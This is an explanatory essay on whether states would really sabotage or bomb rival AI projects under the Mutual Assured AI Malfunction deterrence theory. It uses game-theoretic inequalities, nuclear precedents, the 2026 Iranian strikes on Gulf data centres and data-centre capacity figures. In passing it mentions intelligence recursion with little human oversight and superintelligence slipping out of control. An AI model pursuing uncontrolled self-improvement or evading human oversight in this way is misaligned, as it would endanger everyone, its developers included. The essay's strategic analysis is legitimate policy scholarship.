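# Would States Really Attack Rival AI Projects? The Credibility Objection to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

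## What MAIM threatens and what would make the threat believable

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, is a theory of how rival states will behave as they approach superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) introduced it in their March paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They claim that each major power can expect its rivals to disable any AI project they find too dangerous, and that this expectation will deter it from attempting one. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stalemate in which each side can destroy the other even after being struck first.

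Many critics share the worry about a race to superintelligence but doubt that states would carry out the threat. Sabotaging another great power's most prized technology, or bombing the buildings that house it, could start a war. The credibility objection is that a government may be unwilling to take that risk, and a rival that expects this reluctance will keep building.

### The argument for MAIM

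The argument begins with the harm that one state's superintelligence could do to all the others. Suppose first that the state keeps control of it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that sole access to superhuman AI scientists and engineers would let a state develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and perhaps find a way around its rivals' nuclear forces. Its advantage would then be decisive, meaning that even nuclear-armed rivals could not resist. Promises of peaceful use would do little to reassure them, because nobody could enforce those promises afterwards. Hendrycks and Khoja remark that Russia would take no solace in American assurances.

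If the state loses control of its superintelligence, other countries are no safer. The system itself then endangers everyone, the builder's allies included.

Hendrycks and Khoja see both dangers as most acute during an intelligence recursion, in which many AI systems carry out AI research autonomously and design their successors with little human oversight. A lead of a few months could then become an enormous gap in capability. The gap matters because, as Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI means artificial superintelligence), China is unlikely to lose its standing as a great power if its AI stays nearly as good as America's throughout the recursion. Rivals that stayed level would have little reason to attack each other for fear of domination, though each might still fear that the other would lose control of its AI.

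The argument's other premise is that AI projects are easy to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja, writing in September 2025, point to data centres that hold billions of dollars' worth of hardware and are too large and hot to put underground easily. They describe security at most laboratories as remarkably lax and think a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years. A developer could fix these weaknesses, but doing so would take time and set it back against its competitors.

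Hendrycks and colleagues infer from the danger and the vulnerability together that states will disable projects that threaten them. They also infer that no state will dare to start such a project, since it has to assume that competitors will stop it before completion. The second inference requires more than a prediction of how a frightened state would act, because whether an ambitious state holds back depends on what it believes its rivals would do, and it may be wrong. It could abandon a project that nobody would have attacked, or press on with one that a rival is about to bomb.

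A maiming attack is any act meant to disable or delay a rival's AI project. Hendrycks and colleagues place such acts on an escalation ladder, a ranked series of hostile acts, which in general terms runs as follows:

1. espionage, by which a state learns what its rival is building;
2. covert sabotage, which the attacker hopes to be able to deny;
3. overt cyberattacks on the project;
4. physical strikes on data centres;
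5. wider hostilities, against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder range from spying on a rival's technology, which is routine in peacetime, to a missile strike on its territory, which would be an act of war. MAIM's credibility therefore depends on how much the lower rungs can achieve. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that physical attack is meant as a last resort. They warn that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, a situation they call dangerously unstable.

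### A forecast and a recommendation

MAIM is both a forecast and a piece of advice. Under the heading "MAIM Is the Default", the 2025 paper argues that states can already spy on and cripple each other's AI projects and have reason to do so, so deterrence can begin without a treaty. Elsewhere the paper is more guarded, saying that such a regime "may soon exist" and that it is not advocating attacks.

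Hendrycks and Khoja advise governments to keep their AI projects vulnerable to one another's sabotage and to make the resulting standoff more stable. They call for transparency, verification, a clearer escalation ladder, and talks about red lines, the acts or thresholds that are supposed to trigger a response. They also want states to avoid hardening their projects (burying, dispersing, defending or concealing them) in ways that a rival could read as a drastic escalation.

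In April 2025, Wildeford and Delaney complained in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the original paper blurs the two claims. A defender of MAIM conceded in a comment below their post that the paper could have been clearer, then separated the claims much as above, saying that current projects are vulnerable and that states should work to preserve that vulnerability as the technology changes.

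The credibility objection challenges the forecast that MAIM is the default, which would be wrong if no government would attack. The advice could still serve as a plan for building a threat that does not yet exist, but it would lose its best support. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a race to superintelligence invites sabotage, and possibly preventive war, whether or not anyone adopts their proposals, and that the proposals only turn "unstructured preemption" into something more stable. A reader who doubts that states would attack has less reason to accept the proposals, since they would then add threats to a situation that had few.

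Other researchers take the possibility seriously but are less sure of the forecast. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of possible futures for AI governance, describes a "Threat of Sabotage" regime that may come about by default, without any international cooperation. It also notes considerable uncertainty about whether this regime is likely, what it would look like and how stable it would be.

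### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

Under MAD, a state threatens to retaliate after it is attacked, whereas under MAIM it threatens to attack before a danger has fully developed. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear development, and call the parallel with MAD "pedagogical". Nuclear deterrence has had to hold for generations, but they hope only that MAIM can hold off destabilising projects for some years, until states can move to a regime that they can verify.

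Wildeford and Delaney compared MAIM with MAD, which in their analysis works because of seven features. A nuclear attack is an unmistakable trigger, the victim sees it coming and knows who launched it, and both sides understand the arrangement. They judged these four features to be missing for AI. They judged the other three to be doubtful for AI, namely that enough of the victim's own weapons survive, that those weapons get through, and that nobody easily loses control of a weapon.

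Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this comparison judges a threat to attack first by the standards of retaliation. They have a point about attribution, since a developer who expects sabotage has reason to hesitate even if it could never prove who was responsible. A state that attacks first also does not need its weapons to survive an opening strike. The other requirements are harder to set aside. To stop a project in time, a state has to see it, recognise when it has become intolerable, and have an attack that works. If anything, it needs these more than a retaliating state does, because it acts on an estimate of what the project will become.

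Prevention also gives a government a better reason to carry out its threat than retaliation does. Destroying an enemy's cities recovers nothing for a government whose own are already in ruins, while disabling a dangerous AI project in time removes the danger. But prevention requires the government to strike first, in peacetime, at a country that has not yet harmed it and can still hit back.

### Capability, will and threats one would rather not carry out

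David Abecassis tested MAIM against general deterrence theory in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in April of that year. He describes deterrence as imposing costs on an action to make it less attractive, and gives seven conditions for success, slightly reworded here:

1. The rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
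2. The deterring state can monitor the red line.
3. The deterring state can communicate the red line clearly.
4. The deterring state's capability is credible (*credibility*).
5. The deterring state's will is credible (*credibility*).
6. The threatened cost outweighs the rival's potential net gains.
7. The rival is sufficiently responsive to costs and benefits.

Capability is the technical means to carry out the threat, and will is the resolve to do so despite the consequences for the threatener. Conditions 4 and 5 depend on whether the target believes the threatener has both. A state that does have both still fails to deter if its rival thinks it is bluffing.

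Abecassis questions states' capability more than their will. He doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project, which leads him to the older distinction between deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail, as when a state arms a threatened ally. Deterrence by punishment threatens further harm, such as economic sanctions, that would outweigh the gains even if the act succeeded. Attacks on the AI project itself are a form of denial, while the attacks on unrelated targets at the top rung of the ladder are a form of punishment.

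Abecassis notes that strategists often regard deterrence by denial as steadier than deterrence by punishment, if it is credible. Some of that advantage may not carry over to MAIM. Arming an ally is a defensive step that a government can take long before any crisis. Denial under MAIM means attacking another country's property, so even this milder form of deterrence depends heavily on the attacker's willingness to act.

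The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of why willingness to act is the difficult part. Schelling (1980), a later edition of his book *The Strategy of Conflict*, separates two kinds of threat. The first is a threat to do what one would do anyway, such as fighting if attacked or, for a shop, cutting its price if a competitor does. Such a threat is "no more than a communication of one's own incentives". The second is a threat to do something that would hurt both sides and that one would have no reason to do once the moment came, such as massive retaliation against small encroachments or ramming a car that fails to yield the right of way. This kind may work if the other side believes it, but the threatener has to supply a reason for belief. Schelling suggests staking one's reputation on carrying out the threat, signing a binding contract with a third party, or handing the decision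 to an agent who would not be harmed by carrying it out.

Schelling draws the same contrast in terms of territory in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. Nobody doubts that American troops would defend California, but Frenchmen did doubt that they would defend France, and successive American governments went to great lengths to persuade Moscow that they would. Schelling suggests, as a very tentative rule, that threats to defend the homeland are credible even when unstated, while governments have to work to make threats to fight abroad credible. He adds that governments sometimes made threats sincerely and then changed their minds "when the chips were down". So even a sincere declaration made years ahead may be poor evidence of what a government will do when the time comes.

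Much of the disagreement over MAIM is about what kind of threat it is. Hendrycks and Khoja treat it like a threat to defend one's own territory, as the United States would defend California. They argue that a rival's bid for total dominance endangers a state's survival, so the state would defend itself, and saying so in advance only tells the rival what it should already know. The critics see it as nearer to a threat to defend an ally such as France, because a data centre on another continent, training a model whose capabilities nobody can yet measure, does not look much like an army crossing the border.

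### The objection as a backward argument

The objection uses backward induction, the game theorists' term for reasoning from the last step to the first. At the last step, a rival's project has reached the point at which the threatened state is supposed to attack. That state weighs the likely consequences of attacking and prefers to hold off. The rival foresees this, so it has no reason to stop and continues its project.

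Whether a threatened state gains by attacking depends on three quantities: *D*, the loss it expects if the rival project goes ahead; *C*, the loss it expects from attacking, including any retaliation; and *s*, the chance that an attack averts *D*. The state expects to lose *D* if it does nothing and *C* + (1 − *s*)*D* if it attacks, so it does better to attack only if *C* is smaller than *s* × *D*. The credibility objection is therefore stronger when attacking would bring serious harm to the attacker, when the attack is unreliable, or when the danger seems remote. It is weaker when a government is convinced that its survival is at stake.

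Wildeford and Delaney state the objection most directly: a maiming attack could lead to nuclear escalation, so the target may be able to deter it. Abecassis pressed related doubts about capability. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation had questioned MAIM's stability and effectiveness before either critique appeared. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* has since proposed mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, his colleague at the Center for AI Safety, wrote the main reply, a September 2025 essay that Schmidt and Wang did not sign.

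A more recent paper that raises this doubt shows how much the answer can depend on *D*. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's "ostensibly harmless activity". But they also think that either country might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if that rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

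Delaney estimates the odds for a case in which the United States leads and China might attack. He gives about a 70% chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if America alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect that, he gives about a 60% chance that it will attack in ways that delay American AI by at least six months, and if it does attack, about a 60% chance that America will back down. Multiplying these gives roughly a 25% chance that MAIM works as a forecast, though the figures are one analyst's judgement. Delaney also notes that the last two premises are linked, because China is less likely to attack if it expects America to escalate rather than yield, which resembles the backward argument with the roles reversed.

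The backward argument is clearest when the rival is certain that no attack will come, but governments seldom are. Schelling gives the example of Hungary in 1956, when the West stayed out because it saw a serious chance that Soviet forces would fight and did not think Hungary was worth that risk. A doubtful threat can deter if the possible loss is large. The objection succeeds against MAIM only if the rival thinks a damaging attack is unlikely enough that pursuing superintelligence still seems worth the risk.

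## Would a government order the attack?

The backward argument turns on one decision. A threatened government compares the loss it expects from a rival's AI project (*D*) with the loss it expects from attacking (*C*), and each of these lumps together things that critics and defenders of MAIM dispute separately. As an illustration, suppose that the government attacks if

*p* × *s* × *L* > *k* + *w* × *W*

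where the letters stand for the government's own estimates:

- *p* is the chance that the rival's project, left alone, ends in the government's subjugation;
- *s* is the chance that the attack prevents this;
- *L* is the loss from subjugation;
- *k* is the direct cost of the attack, such as sanctions and damaged alliances;
- *w* is the chance of a major war that the attack adds;
- *W* is the loss from that war.

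The left side is the expected loss the attack would prevent, and the right side is the expected loss it would cause. The table uses invented numbers, with *L* fixed at 100 and *k* at 2.

| *p* | *s* | *w* | *W* | Expected saving | Expected cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 100 | 9 | 12 | hold back |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 100 | 30 | 12 | attack |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 100 | 30 | 32 | hold back |
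| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 300 | 30 | 32 | hold back |

In the second row, the danger is twice as likely as in the first and the attack is more reliable, which is enough to make attacking worthwhile. The last two rows keep the same likelihood and reliability, but the government holds back in both, because the risk of war is higher in one and the government considers war three times as bad as subjugation in the other.

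If a government thinks war and subjugation are equally bad and ignores the direct cost, the rule simplifies to *p* × *s* > *w*, meaning it attacks if doing so removes more risk of ruin than it adds. Real leaders can also wait, and many do not weigh expected losses at all. Covert sabotage would probably have a smaller *w* than a missile strike, so an open attack is the harder case for MAIM.

### Fear of retaliation

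Wildeford and Delaney's main objection, that the target may be able to deter the attack, concerns *w*. Their example is a Chinese cyberattack on an American AI project. They think this could risk nuclear war because the first Trump administration declared in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike.

The review's own wording is looser. The administration said that it would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances", which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Its examples were attacks on civilian populations or infrastructure and on nuclear forces or their command and warning systems. The passage does not name cyberattacks but leaves room for them. Shutting down the power grid in winter would plausibly qualify, while malware that spoiled a training run probably would not. It is less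 clear whether a missile strike on a data centre would qualify. The review therefore gives China good reason to fear nuclear retaliation for attacks at the top of the escalation ladder, but rather less reason to fear it for attacks in the middle.

Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same American posture as evidence that a vague threat can deter. They note that American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, that no rival seems keen to find out which attacks would provoke one, and that nobody has taken down the American power grid by cyberattack. This evidence also helps their critics, because a vague nuclear threat that protects the grid might protect data centres too.

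The threat to retaliate, however, also has a credibility problem. An American president who answered the loss of some data centres with nuclear weapons would invite a nuclear reply against American cities without getting the data centres back, so China might reasonably doubt that any president would do it. Conventional or cyber retaliation is more credible, since the United States could hit Chinese data centres, power stations or military bases without immediately risking its own destruction. Each side might then keep answering the other's attacks until neither could stop, and China could fear that escalation even if it did not expect the first reply to be nuclear.

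A MAIM attacker still has something to save, whereas *s* is zero for a state retaliating after a nuclear strike. But the retaliating state also has little left to lose, so the right side of the inequality is close to zero too. The MAIM attacker risks its cities to save its independence, and a state with more to protect also has more to lose in a war. The advantage over nuclear retaliation is therefore smaller than it first looks. The inequality also leaves out timing. War could begin within hours of the order, while subjugation would be months or years away and might never come.

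However, Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, modelled the race as a game between the United States and China and found that mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium when they play it once. This supports the view that rivals have an incentive to interfere with each other. It is weaker evidence that a government would openly attack a nuclear power, because that government would have to consider what happens afterwards, and a game played once includes later rounds only if the modeller builds them into the payoffs.

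### Would leaders believe in the danger?

Even a government willing to risk war has to be persuaded that the alternative is worse. Wildeford and Delaney argue that the United States or China would have to accept the theoretical case for superintelligence with very high confidence. The inequality suggests that less confidence would be enough. With an expected cost of 12 and an attack that works half the time, any *p* above 0.24 justifies attacking. If the attack works three times in ten, *p* must be above 0.4. But a leader who puts *p* at 0.1 should hold back even if the attack is certain to succeed.

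It is harder to say how a leader would arrive at such a number. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warned that neither side would know when the critical moment in the other's AI development had arrived. Mazarr has since said that MAIM would lock in a mutual threat to "start a war over ambiguous conditions". He finds it hard to imagine intelligence about a rival's progress good enough to justify that.

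The RAND researchers conclude from this ambiguity that the threat lacks credibility, since a government that cannot tell what its rival has built will hesitate. They also conclude that MAIM would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which a government might attack because it had misread the evidence. Both could be true of different leaders, or of the same leader at different times. According to another RAND paper, whose abstract appears in Spanish as *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty may strengthen the pressure for preventive action or discourage leaders from running great risks. A rival could not safely count on uncertainty to discourage an attack, but a threat that depends on the attacker's misjudgement is a poor basis for a deterrence policy.

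Hendrycks and Khoja reply that national security establishments will understand the stakes. They say many American analysts already know the arguments, and it would be unwise to assume Chinese analysts are less alert. They add that intelligence agencies and cyber commands need little reason to spy on a rival's AI projects and prepare to disrupt them, because this is their job even when the stakes are low.

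That argument is convincing about preparation. An agency with access to a rival's networks gives its government a cheaper and more reliable option, which lowers *k* and raises *s*. The argument does much less to show that a head of government would order an attack. Agencies prepare for many operations that their leaders never order, and an analyst who believes superintelligence is near still has to convince a president or a Politburo.

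So far, little suggests that Chinese leaders are convinced. Delaney notes that influential people in China may doubt whether current methods lead to superintelligence at all. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts generally see AI competition as gradual and do not expect a sudden, profound disadvantage. *Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 report by Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reaches a similar view. It says that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that reaches human level across a wide variety of tasks, is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide China's AI community as it guides Silicon Valley, and may never do so. These sources describe current opinion, which a visible breakthrough could change quickly.

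*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise in which participants advised an American president. They first learned that China had decided on a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within twelve months. Then a leading American company announced that it had crossed what it considered the AGI threshold and asked for government support. Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage gave more serious thought to options that might destabilise relations with China. They wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant cutting short the government's usual procedures.

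This fits the claim that governments will take large risks once they believe a rival is about to win. The exercise fits less well with the second reason to attack that Hendrycks and colleagues give, which is loss of control. The participants who worried most about safety were more inclined to give up some advantage and seek an understanding with China. The exercise cannot show what a real president would do, let alone a Chinese leader, and its participants did not have to live with the consequences of their advice.

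In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) set out the variables that push states towards preventive war, applied them to AGI, and worked through three scenarios. They concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, summarised their answer to whether the race makes war more likely as yes, "if people believe in powerful AI". They defined AGI as AI at or above human level, so a government that expected superintelligence soon afterwards would have more to fear than that definition alone implies.

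They also found that a preventive attack is relatively more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than as an attempt to prevent one, a finding they kept in a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. This is a problem for MAIM, which relies on the state that is behind to attack the state that is ahead. The state that is behind has more reason to attack, but the leader may have the better opportunity, since its own AI could help it carry out the attack and withstand the response. Hendrycks and Khoja nonetheless think that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their models.

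### Norms and self-defence

Governments also care whether others would see an attack as legitimate. Wildeford and Delaney note that training an AI model is currently a normal activity, while firing missiles at a data centre is "beyond the pale". MAIM would require nearly the opposite view, with governments treating the largest training runs or data centres as acts of war. Until then, an attacker could expect to lose allies and trade, and the target would find it easier to rally support for retaliation.

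Hendrycks and Khoja accept that few people now see building superintelligence as a grave escalation. They expect this to change as security experts grasp what superintelligence implies, and they note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They argue that once norms have shifted, a government will have little trouble justifying sabotage at home or abroad.

The comparison with 1930 shows that attitudes can change enormously, but people came to accept nuclear deterrence after they had seen what a nuclear weapon did to Hiroshima. A MAIM attacker would have to justify its attack before anyone had seen a superintelligence do anything. A lesser AI disaster or a rival's boasting might prepare people to accept an attack, but a government cannot plan on either.

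There are early signs that some strategists are considering such attacks. Stokes recommends that the United States hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. He lists strikes on Chinese data centres among the extreme options, while acknowledging that they could lead to a general war. Hendrycks and Khoja's case is stronger now that a mainstream think tank discusses the idea openly. But considering an attack falls well short of regarding it as legitimate, and the attacker in Stokes's scenario would be the country that leads in AI.

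The two sides also disagree about who the aggressor would be. Rehman and colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this mistakes self-defence for aggression. They argue that the bid for total dominance is unilateral and coercive, and that a state that sabotages it is trying to keep some balance of power. If the project really is such a bid, this is a strong moral argument, and a government that believed it would be more willing to order the attack.

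It does less to reduce the risk of war, which depends on what the target believes. A government that thinks its companies are doing medical and commercial research will see the attack as unprovoked and respond accordingly. International law is not much help to the attacker either. The United Nations Charter preserves a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers extend that right to attacks that are about to occur, but a training run that might lead to new weapons months later would be hard to describe as an imminent attack.

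### What governments have done about nuclear programmes

The nearest precedents are attempts to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities and killed several of its nuclear scientists, and the United States joined the attack by bombing three sites. None of the three countries attacked had a nuclear weapon, so the attackers were acting on predictions. These attacks support MAIM in one respect, because they show that some governments will use force in peacetime to stop a technology they fear.

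The reaction to these attacks also gives some support to the claim that norms adapt. The United Nations Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid on Iraq, but the attack on Syria about 25 years later drew little public protest.

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), a statistical study of the years 1941 to 2000, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps found that states were more likely to attack a nuclear programme, or to consider it, when they felt highly threatened by the country that owned it. Past violent conflict between the two countries, a highly autocratic government in the target state and divergent foreign policy interests all raised the odds. States that felt threatened enough were willing to accept serious consequences. Much of this pattern fits the United States and China, which fought each other in Korea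 and have divergent interests, although only an American attack would target an autocracy.

But many of the attacks in that period took place during wars already under way, such as the Allied raids on heavy-water production in occupied Norway and Iraq's bombing of Iran's unfinished reactor at Bushehr in the 1980s. Almost all of the attacks were against countries without nuclear weapons. The attacker might lose aircraft or suffer missile strikes in return, but it did not have to fear the destruction of its own cities. In the inequality, *W* was far smaller than it would be between the United States and China.

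Governments have usually held back against stronger opponents. The United States had a nuclear monopoly until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Some American officials and commentators called for preventive war before and after that date, but Presidents Truman and Eisenhower both decided against it. Even without a usable nuclear arsenal, the Soviet Union had an army that could have overrun much of Western Europe. Burdette and Demelash expect attacks to be most likely when a state is trying to preserve a monopoly, but the United States did not attack to preserve its nuclear monopoly, the best-known case of a monopoly on a revolutionary weapon.

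China's nuclear programme is an even more troubling precedent for MAIM. The Kennedy administration studied ways of stopping it and sounded out Moscow about cooperation. In September 1964, a month before China's first test, President Johnson and his senior advisers concluded that they would rather let the test happen than launch an unprovoked, unilateral attack. They chose this even though China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with and American forces were vastly superior.

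Defenders of MAIM can answer that the United States did not face subjugation in either case. It remained far stronger than China, which had only a few weapons, and its nuclear rivalry with the Soviet Union became a stalemate that both countries survived. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, *L* is much larger than it was in 1949 or 1964, and past restraint is weaker evidence of what a government would do now. This is a reasonable answer, but American officials in the late 1940s did not know that a stalemate would hold. Some of them expected a Soviet bomb to bring disaster, and their government still accepted that risk rather than start a war.

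A case from 1969 is closer to what MAIM describes. After fighting broke out on the Sino-Soviet border, the Soviet Union hinted that it might strike China's nuclear facilities, and a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react. China already had a small nuclear force by then. The Soviet Union did not attack, but China agreed to talks that autumn, probably in part because it feared an attack. A threat can have some effect even if the government might never have carried it out, but this one did not stop China's nuclear programme.

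No government has openly bombed a nuclear-armed great power's weapons programme in peacetime. That does not prove that none ever would, especially as states have rarely thought their survival depended on such an attack. Governments have used covert operations much more freely, as with Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges.

### The attacks on data centres in 2026

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain, giving defenders of MAIM their first example of a government deliberately bombing a data centre. The strikes came during the war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and, according to Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers*, killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*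 reports that the strikes knocked out two of the three zones that make up Amazon's cloud region in the Emirates.

Iran's Fars news agency said the attack on the Bahrain site was deliberate and linked it to such centres' support for enemy military and intelligence work. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, notes that the American military uses Amazon's cloud for some of its work, including running Anthropic's AI model Claude. But Just Security, a law and policy journal, knew of no public reports that the military had stored data or run AI in the Gulf centres. Iran was apparently willing to attack on the basis of a general connection between commercial computing and American power.

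The strikes are good evidence that data centres are exposed. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, whom Kahn quotes, points out that an attacker can take one offline by destroying some of its chillers, and he expects such attacks to become more common. But the strikes are much weaker evidence that a government would start a war to stop a rival's AI. Iran was retaliating, not trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence, and its targets were in two small neighbouring states without nuclear weapons. Most importantly, it was already at war with the United States and Israel, so hitting the data centres added little to the risk it already faced. A government that bombed American or Chinese data centres in peacetime would be taking on the full risk of starting a war.

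## Do gradual sabotage and red lines make the threat more believable?

Defenders mainly answer the credibility objection by arguing that a government might order something smaller even if it would never open with a missile strike. Hendrycks and colleagues think strikes on data centres are probably unnecessary, because spies and hackers can do so much damage first. The lower rungs of their escalation ladder include reading a developer's internal messages, stealing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI), degrading training runs and making chips fail more often.

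Hendrycks and Khoja also see the ladder as a way to communicate. A state that steps up its interference shows that it is increasingly alarmed and willing to go further. If talks have failed to settle what is unacceptable, the rival can at least learn from an early attack that it has crossed a line. Abecassis, who doubts much else about MAIM, grants in his MIRI essay that escalating gradually may help convince a rival of the attacker's resolve.

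### Small attacks as signals

Secrecy makes it harder for sabotage to communicate red lines. Hendrycks and colleagues favour some cyberattacks partly because they are hard to detect, since training results vary even without bugs and a developer may mistake sabotage for bad luck. But a developer that makes this mistake has received no warning. Fear of sabotage may deter a developer even if it cannot identify the attacker, but to learn a particular government's red lines, it has to realise that it was attacked and guess who did it. The attacker could admit responsibility in private, but it would then lose the deniability that made the attack safe.

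Low-risk sabotage is also weak evidence that a government would take riskier action. A government might be willing to hack a data centre but never to bomb one, so a rival that catches the hackers still does not know whether missiles could follow. After a long run of minor attacks, the rival might even conclude that the attacker is avoiding anything bigger. Open, risky attacks are stronger evidence of resolve, but they are also the ones governments are most reluctant to order.

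In the attacker's inequality from the previous section, suppose that the chance *p* of subjugation is 0.3 and the chance *s* that covert sabotage prevents it is 0.1. The direct cost *k* is 1, the added chance of war *w* is 0.01, and subjugation and war each count as a loss of 100. The sabotage then has an expected benefit of 3 and an expected cost of 2, so it is worth ordering. But it lowers the risk of subjugation only from 30% to 27%.

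Repeating the attack reduces the risk only so far. If every further attack removes a tenth of the remaining risk at the same cost, the first four are worth ordering. The fifth would save slightly less than its cost of 2, so the attacker stops after four, with the risk still at about 20%. A real target would also fix the weakness after the first attack or two. For MAIM's defenders, the problem is that there may be no attack that is both believable to a rival and strong enough to stop it.

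The threat may be more believable if sabotage only has to delay a project, since a delay could give the threatened state time to catch up or negotiate. But sabotage closes the gap only if it slows the leader more than the leader's own sabotage slows everyone else. Two states trading small attacks also might not settle into a stable routine. Root's one-round game ended in mutual sabotage. Root then modelled repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes, and found that each made the rivalry less stable.

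### How much sabotage can stop

The best-known case of covert sabotage against a strategic programme is Stuxnet. Abecassis notes that the worm probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. He expects AI hardware to be a harder target, because it may come from several manufacturers and belong to several organisations, whose staff could switch off the power before an attack spread. Tampering with a training run might achieve even less, because developers track a model's performance closely during training and can go back to the last good copy.

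Stuxnet fits both halves of the dilemma. It did not lead to war, which suggests that covert sabotage can be fairly safe for the attacker, but Iran replaced the broken machines and went on enriching uranium. The 11% figure cannot provide a value of *s* for AI projects, however. It comes from a single case, and a share of machines is a poor measure of how many months Iran lost. Centrifuges are also an imperfect guide to data centres, where thousands of chips may depend on the same cooling system.

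The record of cyberattacks also gives the critics some support. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that very damaging cyberattacks have been rare, even in wars involving countries with leading cyber forces. They conclude that such countries struggle to severely damage a chosen target, as opposed to doing smaller and less specific harm. They also doubt that MAIM could do more than slow AI progress, because improvements in algorithms and chips do not depend on any particular computing cluster.

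Abecassis also draws on two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which players act as governments and companies in an AI race. The American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. He had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberwarfare or even missile strikes halted AI development.

He calls this a limited sample. Another weakness is that the outcome of a player's cyberattack depends on the organisers' assumptions about how well sabotage works. The exercises are better evidence of what people playing the role of a government are willing to try. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports a result that favours MAIM. The developers of a board game about the AI race found that governments in the game that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader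 from deploying transformative AI.

### A few sites or hundreds

People also disagree about how much an attacker has to destroy. Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. MAIM's defenders think far fewer targets matter. The defender who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's post described the present as a time of "terrible security and few frontier datacenters".

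The research group Epoch AI tracks large AI data centres through satellite images, permits and company statements. In late November 2026 it covered 99 of them, with a combined capacity of 15.7 gigawatts for computing hardware. The five largest, all in the United States, accounted for 4.4 gigawatts, or 28%:

| Site | Main user or owner | Capacity (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 |
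| New Carlisle | Anthropic and Amazon | 1,037 |
| Stargate Abilene | OpenAI | 824 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 |

These are big, visible targets, but most AI computing happens elsewhere. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the 86 sites it covered in September 2026 held an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. An attacker trying to shut down a country's whole AI industry would indeed face something like Mazarr's hundreds of targets.

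MAIM requires less than that, since the attacker only has to disable one dangerous project. Some developers have kept a large share of their computing power at one or two sites. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 xAI had computing power equal to 600,000 to 700,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with the equivalent of about 550,000 in two Memphis data centres. Anthropic had the equivalent of a million or more, with around half a million on a single campus in Indiana. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million and rented its capacity from cloud companies.

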